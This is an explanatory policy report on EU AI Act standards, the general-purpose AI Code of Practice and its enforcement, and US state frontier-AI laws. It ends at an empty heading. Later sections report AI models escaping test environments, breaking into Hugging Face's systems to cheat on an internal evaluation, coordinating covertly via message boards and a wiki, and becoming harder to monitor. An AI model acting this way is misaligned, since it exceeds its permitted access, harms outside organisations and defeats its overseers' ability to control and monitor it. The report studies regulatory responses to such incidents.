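JTC 21 fell well behind schedule, so in October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. The boards asked for a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to skip the formal vote after a positive public enquiry. JTC 21 would then address the comments only in the next version, so a standard could gain legal effect with faults that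 someone had already pointed out. CEN and CENELEC said that the working groups would still see each draft, that the enquiry would remain open to everyone, and that the measures were exceptional and temporary.

Even the target in this plan was the last quarter of 2026, after the duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August. Lawmakers therefore postponed the duties through the 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Official Journal published nine days before that deadline. Systems in the Annex III areas now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The duties remain largely the same.

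The amendment gives two reasons for extending the deadline. The standards were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. Without standards, companies have to devise their own methods, prove that they comply, and perhaps redo the work when the standards appear. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in compliance costs for certain high-risk systems, so repeating the work could be expensive for a small company with several products. The lack of authorities is perhaps the better argument, because a law that nobody enforces mainly burdens companies that would have behaved well anyway.

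However, the Act never made compliance depend on standards. A developer can test a hiring tool for bias, keep logs and write honest instructions without waiting for JTC 21's standards. Much of the harm from the delay falls on job applicants. Anti-discrimination and data protection laws still protect them, but don't generally require a developer to test its tool for bias before selling it.

The delay will also leave more systems exempt from the new duties after 2027. Article 111 of the Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that launches its tool in November 2027 could go on selling the same design without meeting the duties.

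Postponing a law because its standards are late also gives some of the companies that help write those standards a reason to work slowly, since they would gain from a later start. The Commission had proposed tying the start to the availability of standards, which would have strengthened that incentive. The final law has fixed dates, so slow drafting can't delay it again unless lawmakers agree to another amendment.

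The new date for Annex III looks feasible but tight. EN 18286 took about a year to go from enquiry to citation. At the same pace, the Commission would cite prEN 18228 around May 2027, leaving companies about seven months to apply it. prEN 18228 also depends on another draft, covering logging, transparency and human oversight, which JTC 21 has since split into three.

### Who writes the standards

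In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about the Commission's role in this process. It argued that a few large companies dominate the drafting and that the public cannot see who the experts are. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, and to make consultants disclose their clients. It also asked for a better balance of interests.

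The complaint matters because the drafters decide more than technical details. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* noted that they also make "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights. For instance, an annex to prEN 18228 covers how a developer should decide which interferences with those rights are acceptable.

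The Commission and the standards bodies hardly dispute that the drafting is closed to outsiders. CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the participating organisations, and their online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs that person. The Commission therefore has no official figures on how many of the experts work for industry.

In response to the complaint about dominance, it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21. This is weak evidence against the complaint, because the full results are on a platform that needs a login, and a headcount doesn't show who has the time to write drafts and attend every meeting. The Commission's evaluation of European standardisation found that groups representing consumers, workers, small businesses and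 the environment still struggle with the length and cost of the work, despite EU grants.

These groups do have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group responsible for both EN 18286 and prEN 18228. ANEC, which represents European consumers in standardisation, has experts in every working group. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning.

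The Commission also defended industry's role, arguing that companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards, and that conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own expert groups would shut out anyone who develops AI. That is a fair objection to excluding companies, but it doesn't explain why the public can't know which ones take part. On disclosure, the Commission said that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies with commercial interests, since they hold copyright in the standards and their members sell them. CEN and CENELEC pointed to the public enquiry, a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

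The EU's Court of Justice had already weakened part of this defence in March 2024, when it ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing them. CEN and CENELEC responded that the judgment left their copyright intact (Euronews, 2024). The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards once it has cited them, but not drafts or minutes, because those have no legal effect. By that reasoning, anyone can now ask the Commission for EN 18286, but not for a record of how JTC 21 arrived at the text.

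The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration (summarised in European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions, which the Commission is free to reject.

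It is unclear from the texts alone whether industry has weakened the standards. The draft lets developers set their own risk limits, as one would expect if companies controlled the committee. But ISO 14971, the long-established risk management standard for medical devices, also leaves acceptable risk levels to the manufacturer, and a standard for every kind of high-risk AI could hardly set one number for all of them. The minutes might show whether anyone in JTC 21 proposed firmer limits and who opposed them, but they are confidential.

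## What must developers of general-purpose models do under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply whatever products people later build on them. Every developer of such a model must document it and respect copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for large-scale dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties began in August 2025. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for hiring tools and other high-risk systems, but it did not delay the duties for general-purpose models. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It has since questioned dozens of developers, but by 6 December it had not announced a fine or an order against any.

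### Duties for every general-purpose model

The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can generate language, images or video. This compute threshold is low by current standards. The smaller of the two example models in the first section was trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, 60 times the threshold.

A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a developer if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the same example model, the threshold would be 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The maker of the hiring tool would use far less to fine-tune a model on thousands of CVs.

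Article 53 of the Act sets out the basic duties. The developer must write technical documentation covering matters such as the model's design, training data, compute and energy use, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must give other information to companies that build on the model, so that they can learn what the model does badly. It must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which lets publishers opt their works out of data mining. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training, using the AI Office's template.

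Developers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

The public summary is the easiest of these duties for outsiders to check. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August 2026 that many developers had published little or no information about their training data in the first year. Some may have been relying on the extra time for older models. Still, the Commission couldn't fine anyone during that year, and the legal duty alone seems to have changed little.

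### Extra duties above 10^25 FLOP

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model's training compute reaches 10^25 FLOP, or after learning that it will. The Act presumes that models above this threshold pose systemic risk. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its capabilities and number of users. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to models that need closer examination.

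Article 55 adds four duties. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and it must protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. Under these rules, a developer can release a model without waiting for anyone's approval.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

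Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing is enough or how quickly a developer has to report. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides many such details. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from around a thousand participants, and the Commission approved it as an adequate way to show compliance. Following the code doesn't give a developer the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

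The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright describe the basic duties in more detail. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and a developer that signs it must take the following steps.

The developer first writes a safety framework describing how it will assess and reduce risks across all its models, and sends the AI Office an unredacted copy. It then identifies the systemic risks of each model. Every signatory to the Code must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The developer must also look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights.

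Next, the developer analyses each risk. For biological weapons, this might mean testing whether the model can help a novice obtain and grow a pathogen. Evaluators need enough time and computing power to bring out the model's full abilities. They also need a version with few safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer may still have the knowledge.

The developer compares the results with acceptance criteria it set in its framework. These are normally tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. For example, a model in the first tier might save a trained biologist some time, while a model in the second could guide a novice. The developer must leave a safety margin because tests can miss abilities that users later discover. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must either add safeguards and reassess the risk, or hold back, restrict or withdraw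 the model.

As with ISO/IEC 42001, the developer sets its own criteria, but it has to defend them to a regulator. By the time of release, it sends the AI Office a model report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable, how large the safety margin is and what could invalidate that explanation. It can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it acts in good faith and provides an interim report. For its most capable models, it updates the report at least every six months.

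The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A developer can do without them if its model is about as safe as, or safer than, an accepted reference model for the risk in question. It can also do without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found no one qualified. In that case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The developer initially decides whether either exception applies, and the AI Office may not see its reasons until the model is on the market.

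After release, the developer must report serious incidents. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm and is counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
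| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer sends a follow-up at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The first report can be brief, so the two-day deadline mainly serves to warn the authorities.

Finally, a signatory must decide who is responsible for managing risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, which means checking that the rest of the process works. The people in these roles need money, staff, computing power and access to information. Assurance may take the most effort for the developers that scored zero on internal audit in Stelling and colleagues' assessment.

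### Who signed the Code

The Commission's list of signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list.

Refusing the Code doesn't remove the legal duties. Meta still has to document its models, publish training summaries and, for a model with systemic risk, do everything in Article 55. It has to show that its own methods are adequate, and the guidelines suggest comparing them with the Code and explaining the gaps. xAI is in the same position for transparency and copyright. The Commission has said such companies may receive more requests for information, because it knows less about how they comply. It mainly checks whether signatories follow the Code, and it may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

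### Powers and penalties

The Commission, not national authorities, enforces these rules through the AI Office. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out its powers by article. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or have someone else do so, and demand the access it needs. Article 93 lets it order a developer to comply, reduce a risk, restrict a model in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. Before issuing such an order, the Commission usually holds a "structured dialogue" in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

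Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the developer breaks the rules, refuses access to a model, or gives false, incomplete or misleading answers. According to Euractiv, if a developer ignores a first request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for continued silence. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters.

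For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine of 3% would be $600 million, or about 11 days' sales. That is a substantial loss, but a company that expects to gain more from an early release might risk it. An order to withdraw the model could cost more. If the same company earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, losing those sales for about 55 days would cost as much as the maximum fine. The €15 million figure matters only to developers with annual revenue below €500 million. For a developer with €50 million, it is 30% of a year's revenue.

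### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler found the AI Office very cooperative before August and thinks it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

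The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had contacted more than 30 companies (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). That number is a poor measure of safety enforcement. Euractiv had reported a few days earlier that the questions to more than 30 companies were about copyright. Only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety, and the Commission did not name them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them.

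In its safety questions, the Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they act on safety advice from outsiders and how they monitor the use of a released model. The answers about outside advice may be as revealing as those about access, because an evaluator's report has little effect if the developer can ignore it.

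OpenAI and Anthropic came under closer scrutiny because their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during testing in the summer, including those of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. It judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

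On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson's response that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. So four months after its powers began, the Commission had publicly used only the mildest of them. That is not especially slow for a regulator whose case must survive in court, but frontier developers may release several models during an investigation.

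Lawyers quoted by Constantin think the incidents fall outside the Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Virkkunen maintains that the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). Stanciuc reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

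The Commission has two reasonable arguments. First, its guidelines say that the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk covers a model's whole life, starting with the main training run. Second, the exemption applies only before a model is on the market. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the models involved in the Hugging Face breach was OpenAI's flagship, Sol. If that version was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI would find it hard to invoke the exemption for it. For a model that the developer had never released, the lawyers' reading is stronger. If that reading prevails, the EU could question a developer about its released models but would have little power over the most capable ones, which companies often use internally first.

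Incident reporting has also had problems. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a corporate blog post. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on another episode, in which its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Cornelißen notes that a spokesperson would not say when the report arrived, although OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the episode for weeks before confirming it publicly. It is debatable whether misuse of a wiki counts as a serious incident, but outsiders cannot tell whether any developer meets the Code's deadlines unless the Commission publishes the dates.

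### Thirty-six evaluators

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan. The Commission counted more than 125 people in the whole office in 2025, but many of them work on other matters, such as promoting AI research. The evaluation unit has to read the model reports and judge whether a developer's tests were good enough. It may also have to run its own tests on models that change every few months.

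The unit has some help. The Commission can hire outside experts for an evaluation, and the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser. Cornelißen reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September and was testing both. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints from the public, companies that build on a model, and whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel may be the most valuable, because an employee can reveal a test result that the developer left out of its report and that even a much larger unit might never find.

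### Too trusting or too demanding

Advocates of stricter enforcement object that the system relies on developers' own statements. In an open letter to EU leaders in November, three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them, Uuk reports. Developers calculate the training compute that is compared with the threshold. If a developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 2 × 10^25, the AI Office has no measurement of its own to check that figure against. The developer also designs most of the tests, chooses the outside evaluators and writes the report on the results.

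Defenders of the Act can reply that most regulation, including tax and drug approval, starts with what companies declare and uses penalties and spot checks to keep them honest. The Commission can fine a developer for a misleading answer even if the model is safe, and it can run its own tests. This can work, but only if developers face a credible chance of being caught. Pollution audits in Gujarat improved when someone took a second reading, and the Commission has not yet announced any tests of its own under Article 92.

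Some developers, by contrast, think the Code asks too much. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI praised the safety provisions but called the copyright chapter an overreach. Kaplan's objections have some merit. CSIS notes that the Code asks for third-party evaluations, which the Act does not mandate and which are controversial in both Europe and the United States. The uncertainty is real too. In October 2026, 15 months after the Code appeared, the Commission published a report on how to interpret just one of its commitments, on who is responsible for risk, and said that the part about defining roles most needed clarification.

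The Code is legally voluntary, but a company that stays out has to design its own method, compare it with the Code and expect more questions. Even without the Code, Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, so a company that rejected outside testing would still have to show that its own testing was as good. The Code also makes allowances, such as exceptions to outside evaluation and, in some cases, extra time to submit the model report.

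When the EU agreed the Act in 2023, only a handful of models had passed the 10^25 FLOP threshold for the full set of duties, and their developers were among the best-funded companies in the world. As more models cross the threshold, those duties will reach smaller developers. The Commission can raise the threshold as technology changes. Doing so would spare those developers and leave the 36 evaluators with fewer models to examine, but it would also exempt some capable models unless the Commission designated them individually.

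## What do California, New York and Illinois require of frontier developers?

Three US states have passed laws aimed at the developers of frontier models. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the main duties in Illinois's SB 315 start on 1 January 2028. All three require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report the worst incidents to the state. None sets a level of danger at which a developer must hold a model back. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, came closer to doing so, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

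### SB 1047 and what its successors dropped

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and at least $100 million of computing to train, along with expensive fine-tuned versions of them. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors and report incidents within 72 hours. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were. CSIS calls the shutdown requirement one of the bill's most controversial provisions and notes that European negotiators never considered anything like it for the AI Act.

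The bill also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. If a violation hurt someone or put the public in imminent danger, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30% for a repeat violation.

Unusually, eight of California's members of Congress intervened against the bill. In his veto message, Newsom argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same weakness. It kept the 10^26 compute threshold and added a revenue test that spares smaller companies most of the duties.

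After the veto, Newsom commissioned an expert report, published in June 2025, which recommended transparency, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed it in part. An analysis for the California Assembly described SB 53 as "much narrower" than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach". SB 53 dropped the shutdown duty, the limit on releases, the rules for computing clusters and the penalties tied to training costs. Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry.

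### How SB 53 binds a developer to its own framework

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives 1 January 2026 as the law's effective date. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

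Outsiders can't easily tell which companies these are. According to CSIS, Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, listed only three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. These estimates depend on what developers disclose, so the true number is probably higher.

When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a short report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents and may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer must do much more, including have a safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework".

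The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it handles risks from models that it uses only internally. The statute requires the developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework, and to review it every year.

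The last of these duties makes a company's promises legally binding. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that, before releasing any new model, it will have two outside teams test whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. If it releases a model after only one team has finished, it breaks California law, even if the model turns out to be harmless. A competitor that promised only to consider outside testing where appropriate could release the same model without any outside tests and still comply.

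The statute lets a developer change its framework without anyone's approval. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The statute leaves unclear whether the old published version still binds the developer during those 30 days.

With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outsiders were involved. It can redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and why. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The state therefore receives some information about unreleased models, although the developer decides what the assessment covers.

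### Fifty people or a billion dollars

All these duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

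- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

An autonomous cyberattack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would fall below both thresholds. Ten separate attacks that each caused $200 million of damage would also fall below them, unless they counted as a single incident. The definition excludes a fall in a company's share price, information already available elsewhere in much the same form, and lawful activity by the federal government. It also doesn't cover discrimination by hiring tools, regardless of how many applicants are rejected.

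A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual anonymized summary, which should give the public a count of incidents but little chance to check how a particular company behaved.

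### Whistleblowers and penalties

California depends heavily on employees to report problems because it has few ways of looking inside a company. SB 53 protects a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company. If an employee shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they have done in response.

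However, the whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this limit to late amendments. An engineer who trains models and notices that a colleague has skipped a safety test may not qualify. Contractors would not qualify either, although SB 1047 would have protected them in some cases. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a breach of the law, so the gap is widest for an engineer who discovers a serious danger when no rule has been broken. This could easily happen because companies write most of the rules.

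Large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large, with revenue of $500 million, and 0.005% for a company with revenue of $20 billion. The maximum EU fine for the larger company would be $600 million, or 3%. Fines for several violations could add up, and a lawsuit also brings bad publicity and a search through internal documents, which a developer may fear more than the fine. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident also breaks the law, but the statute sets no fine for it.

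### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with legislators to rewrite it to resemble California's law, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The bill as first introduced also required outside audits and protected whistleblowers, but legislators removed both provisions before passing it.

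The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definitions almost word for word. But it also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to administer the law, and the largest developers pay for that office. The office can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. This power may become the most important difference between the two states' laws, because New York could ask for more information without waiting for its legislature. Large developers must also file a statement identifying themselves and their main owners before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The office will publish a list of those that have filed, which should make it easier to tell which companies the laws cover.

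*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 and describes it as the first of these state laws to require a yearly independent audit.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish and follow a framework | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
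| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

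Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have experience working with experts in frontier model safety and to have no financial interest in the developer. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted versions of the developer's published documents and anything else reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

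The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real power. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency are entitled only to a redacted copy.

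In the earlier example, an audit like this could catch the developer that promised two outside tests and ran one. Without an auditor, the public would probably learn of the missing test only if an employee revealed it. But the auditor checks compliance with the act, which mostly means compliance with the developer's own framework, so the competitor that promised only to consider outside testing would pass.

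The developer also chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year. Illinois bans paying auditors for a particular result, but they still have an incentive to please the developer so that they are hired again. The state has adopted none of the measures that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest, such as assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund. The Illinois audit is still stricter than an ISO 42001 certificate in some ways, since the developer has to publish the findings and can't limit the audit to one division.

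A federal law could override all three statutes, and the White House has pressed for one. Illinois will let developers comply with its statute by following equivalent federal rules, but only if those rules also require independent audits.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. They exploited a security vulnerability and were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI staff later told a security conference that the models had worked together through message boards, without human involvement. OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in.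 *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

An AI system escaped its developer's control and attacked another company, which is close to what the lawmakers who wrote SB 53 said they feared. But California said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and comparing the incident with each one shows how the state could reach that conclusion.

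The first is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so the incident would not appear to qualify even if the models had copied a frontier model's weights from Hugging Face.

The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The conduct fits the definition of catastrophic risk very well, since models that had evaded control carried out a cyberattack without human oversight. But the incident falls short on scale, as nothing in the public accounts suggests more than 50 people seriously injured or $1 billion in damage. Damage to OpenAI's reputation, and any resulting fall in its value to investors, would not count towards the $1 billion.

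The next category is loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI clearly lost control of the models for a time, but again there was no known injury.

The fourth kind requires no injury or damage, and here the state's answer is more debatable. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

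OpenAI could argue that its models exploited a technical flaw without deceiving anyone. A critic could answer that the models were trying to cheat on OpenAI's own test. OpenAI could also argue that the escape happened during an evaluation, but that would be a good defense only if the evaluation was designed to see whether the models would deceive their developer. A test of how well a model can hack a practice target is not designed to make it break out and attack a real company.

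The hardest question is whether the incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Two models that can escape and break into a company without help seem more dangerous than models that have only done so in exercises. But the statute does not specify a baseline for the increase. If OpenAI already knew that the models could hack at this level, it could argue that the episode revealed little new about their capabilities. But the episode did reveal that the models would use those capabilities without permission, which a regulator could reasonably treat as an increase in risk. California could therefore probably have relied on the fourth category, though a court might have disagreed.

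The main obstacle to applying SB 53 to the incident was the amount of harm. Internal testing alone did not exempt the incident. The law's reporting form asks whether an incident involved internal use, so such incidents were clearly expected. The law may have a separate gap for models early in training, because it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 FLOP.

New York and Illinois copied California's four categories of incident. They give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. But if their officials interpret the definition as California's did, a developer would not have to report a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in to them either. The EU's Code of Practice lists serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate category, with a five-day deadline.

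### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it would define as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

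This definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in regardless of how many people were injured or how much money was lost. It is also rather narrow, because a model could hide its abilities from its developer, or copy itself to another of the developer's own machines, without threatening an outsider's confidential information.

OpenAI may have had more than one motive. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes an executive at another company who thinks smaller rivals would struggle to absorb the cost, which would help OpenAI keep its lead. OpenAI itself has described its new safeguards as causing "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that has already paid for such measures gains if its competitors have to pay too. The proposal could still be a good one, since the public also benefits if every frontier developer monitors its models, but legislators have reason to check whether each requirement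 suits companies other than OpenAI.

Wiener told Pho's newspaper, Mission Local, that Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. The bill might have helped in this case because it would have required developers to be able to shut models down and to report incidents sooner, but nobody can know whether it would have prevented the escape. On 18 September, LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that the governor had responded to the incidents by ordering new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed.

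### Two alleged breaches

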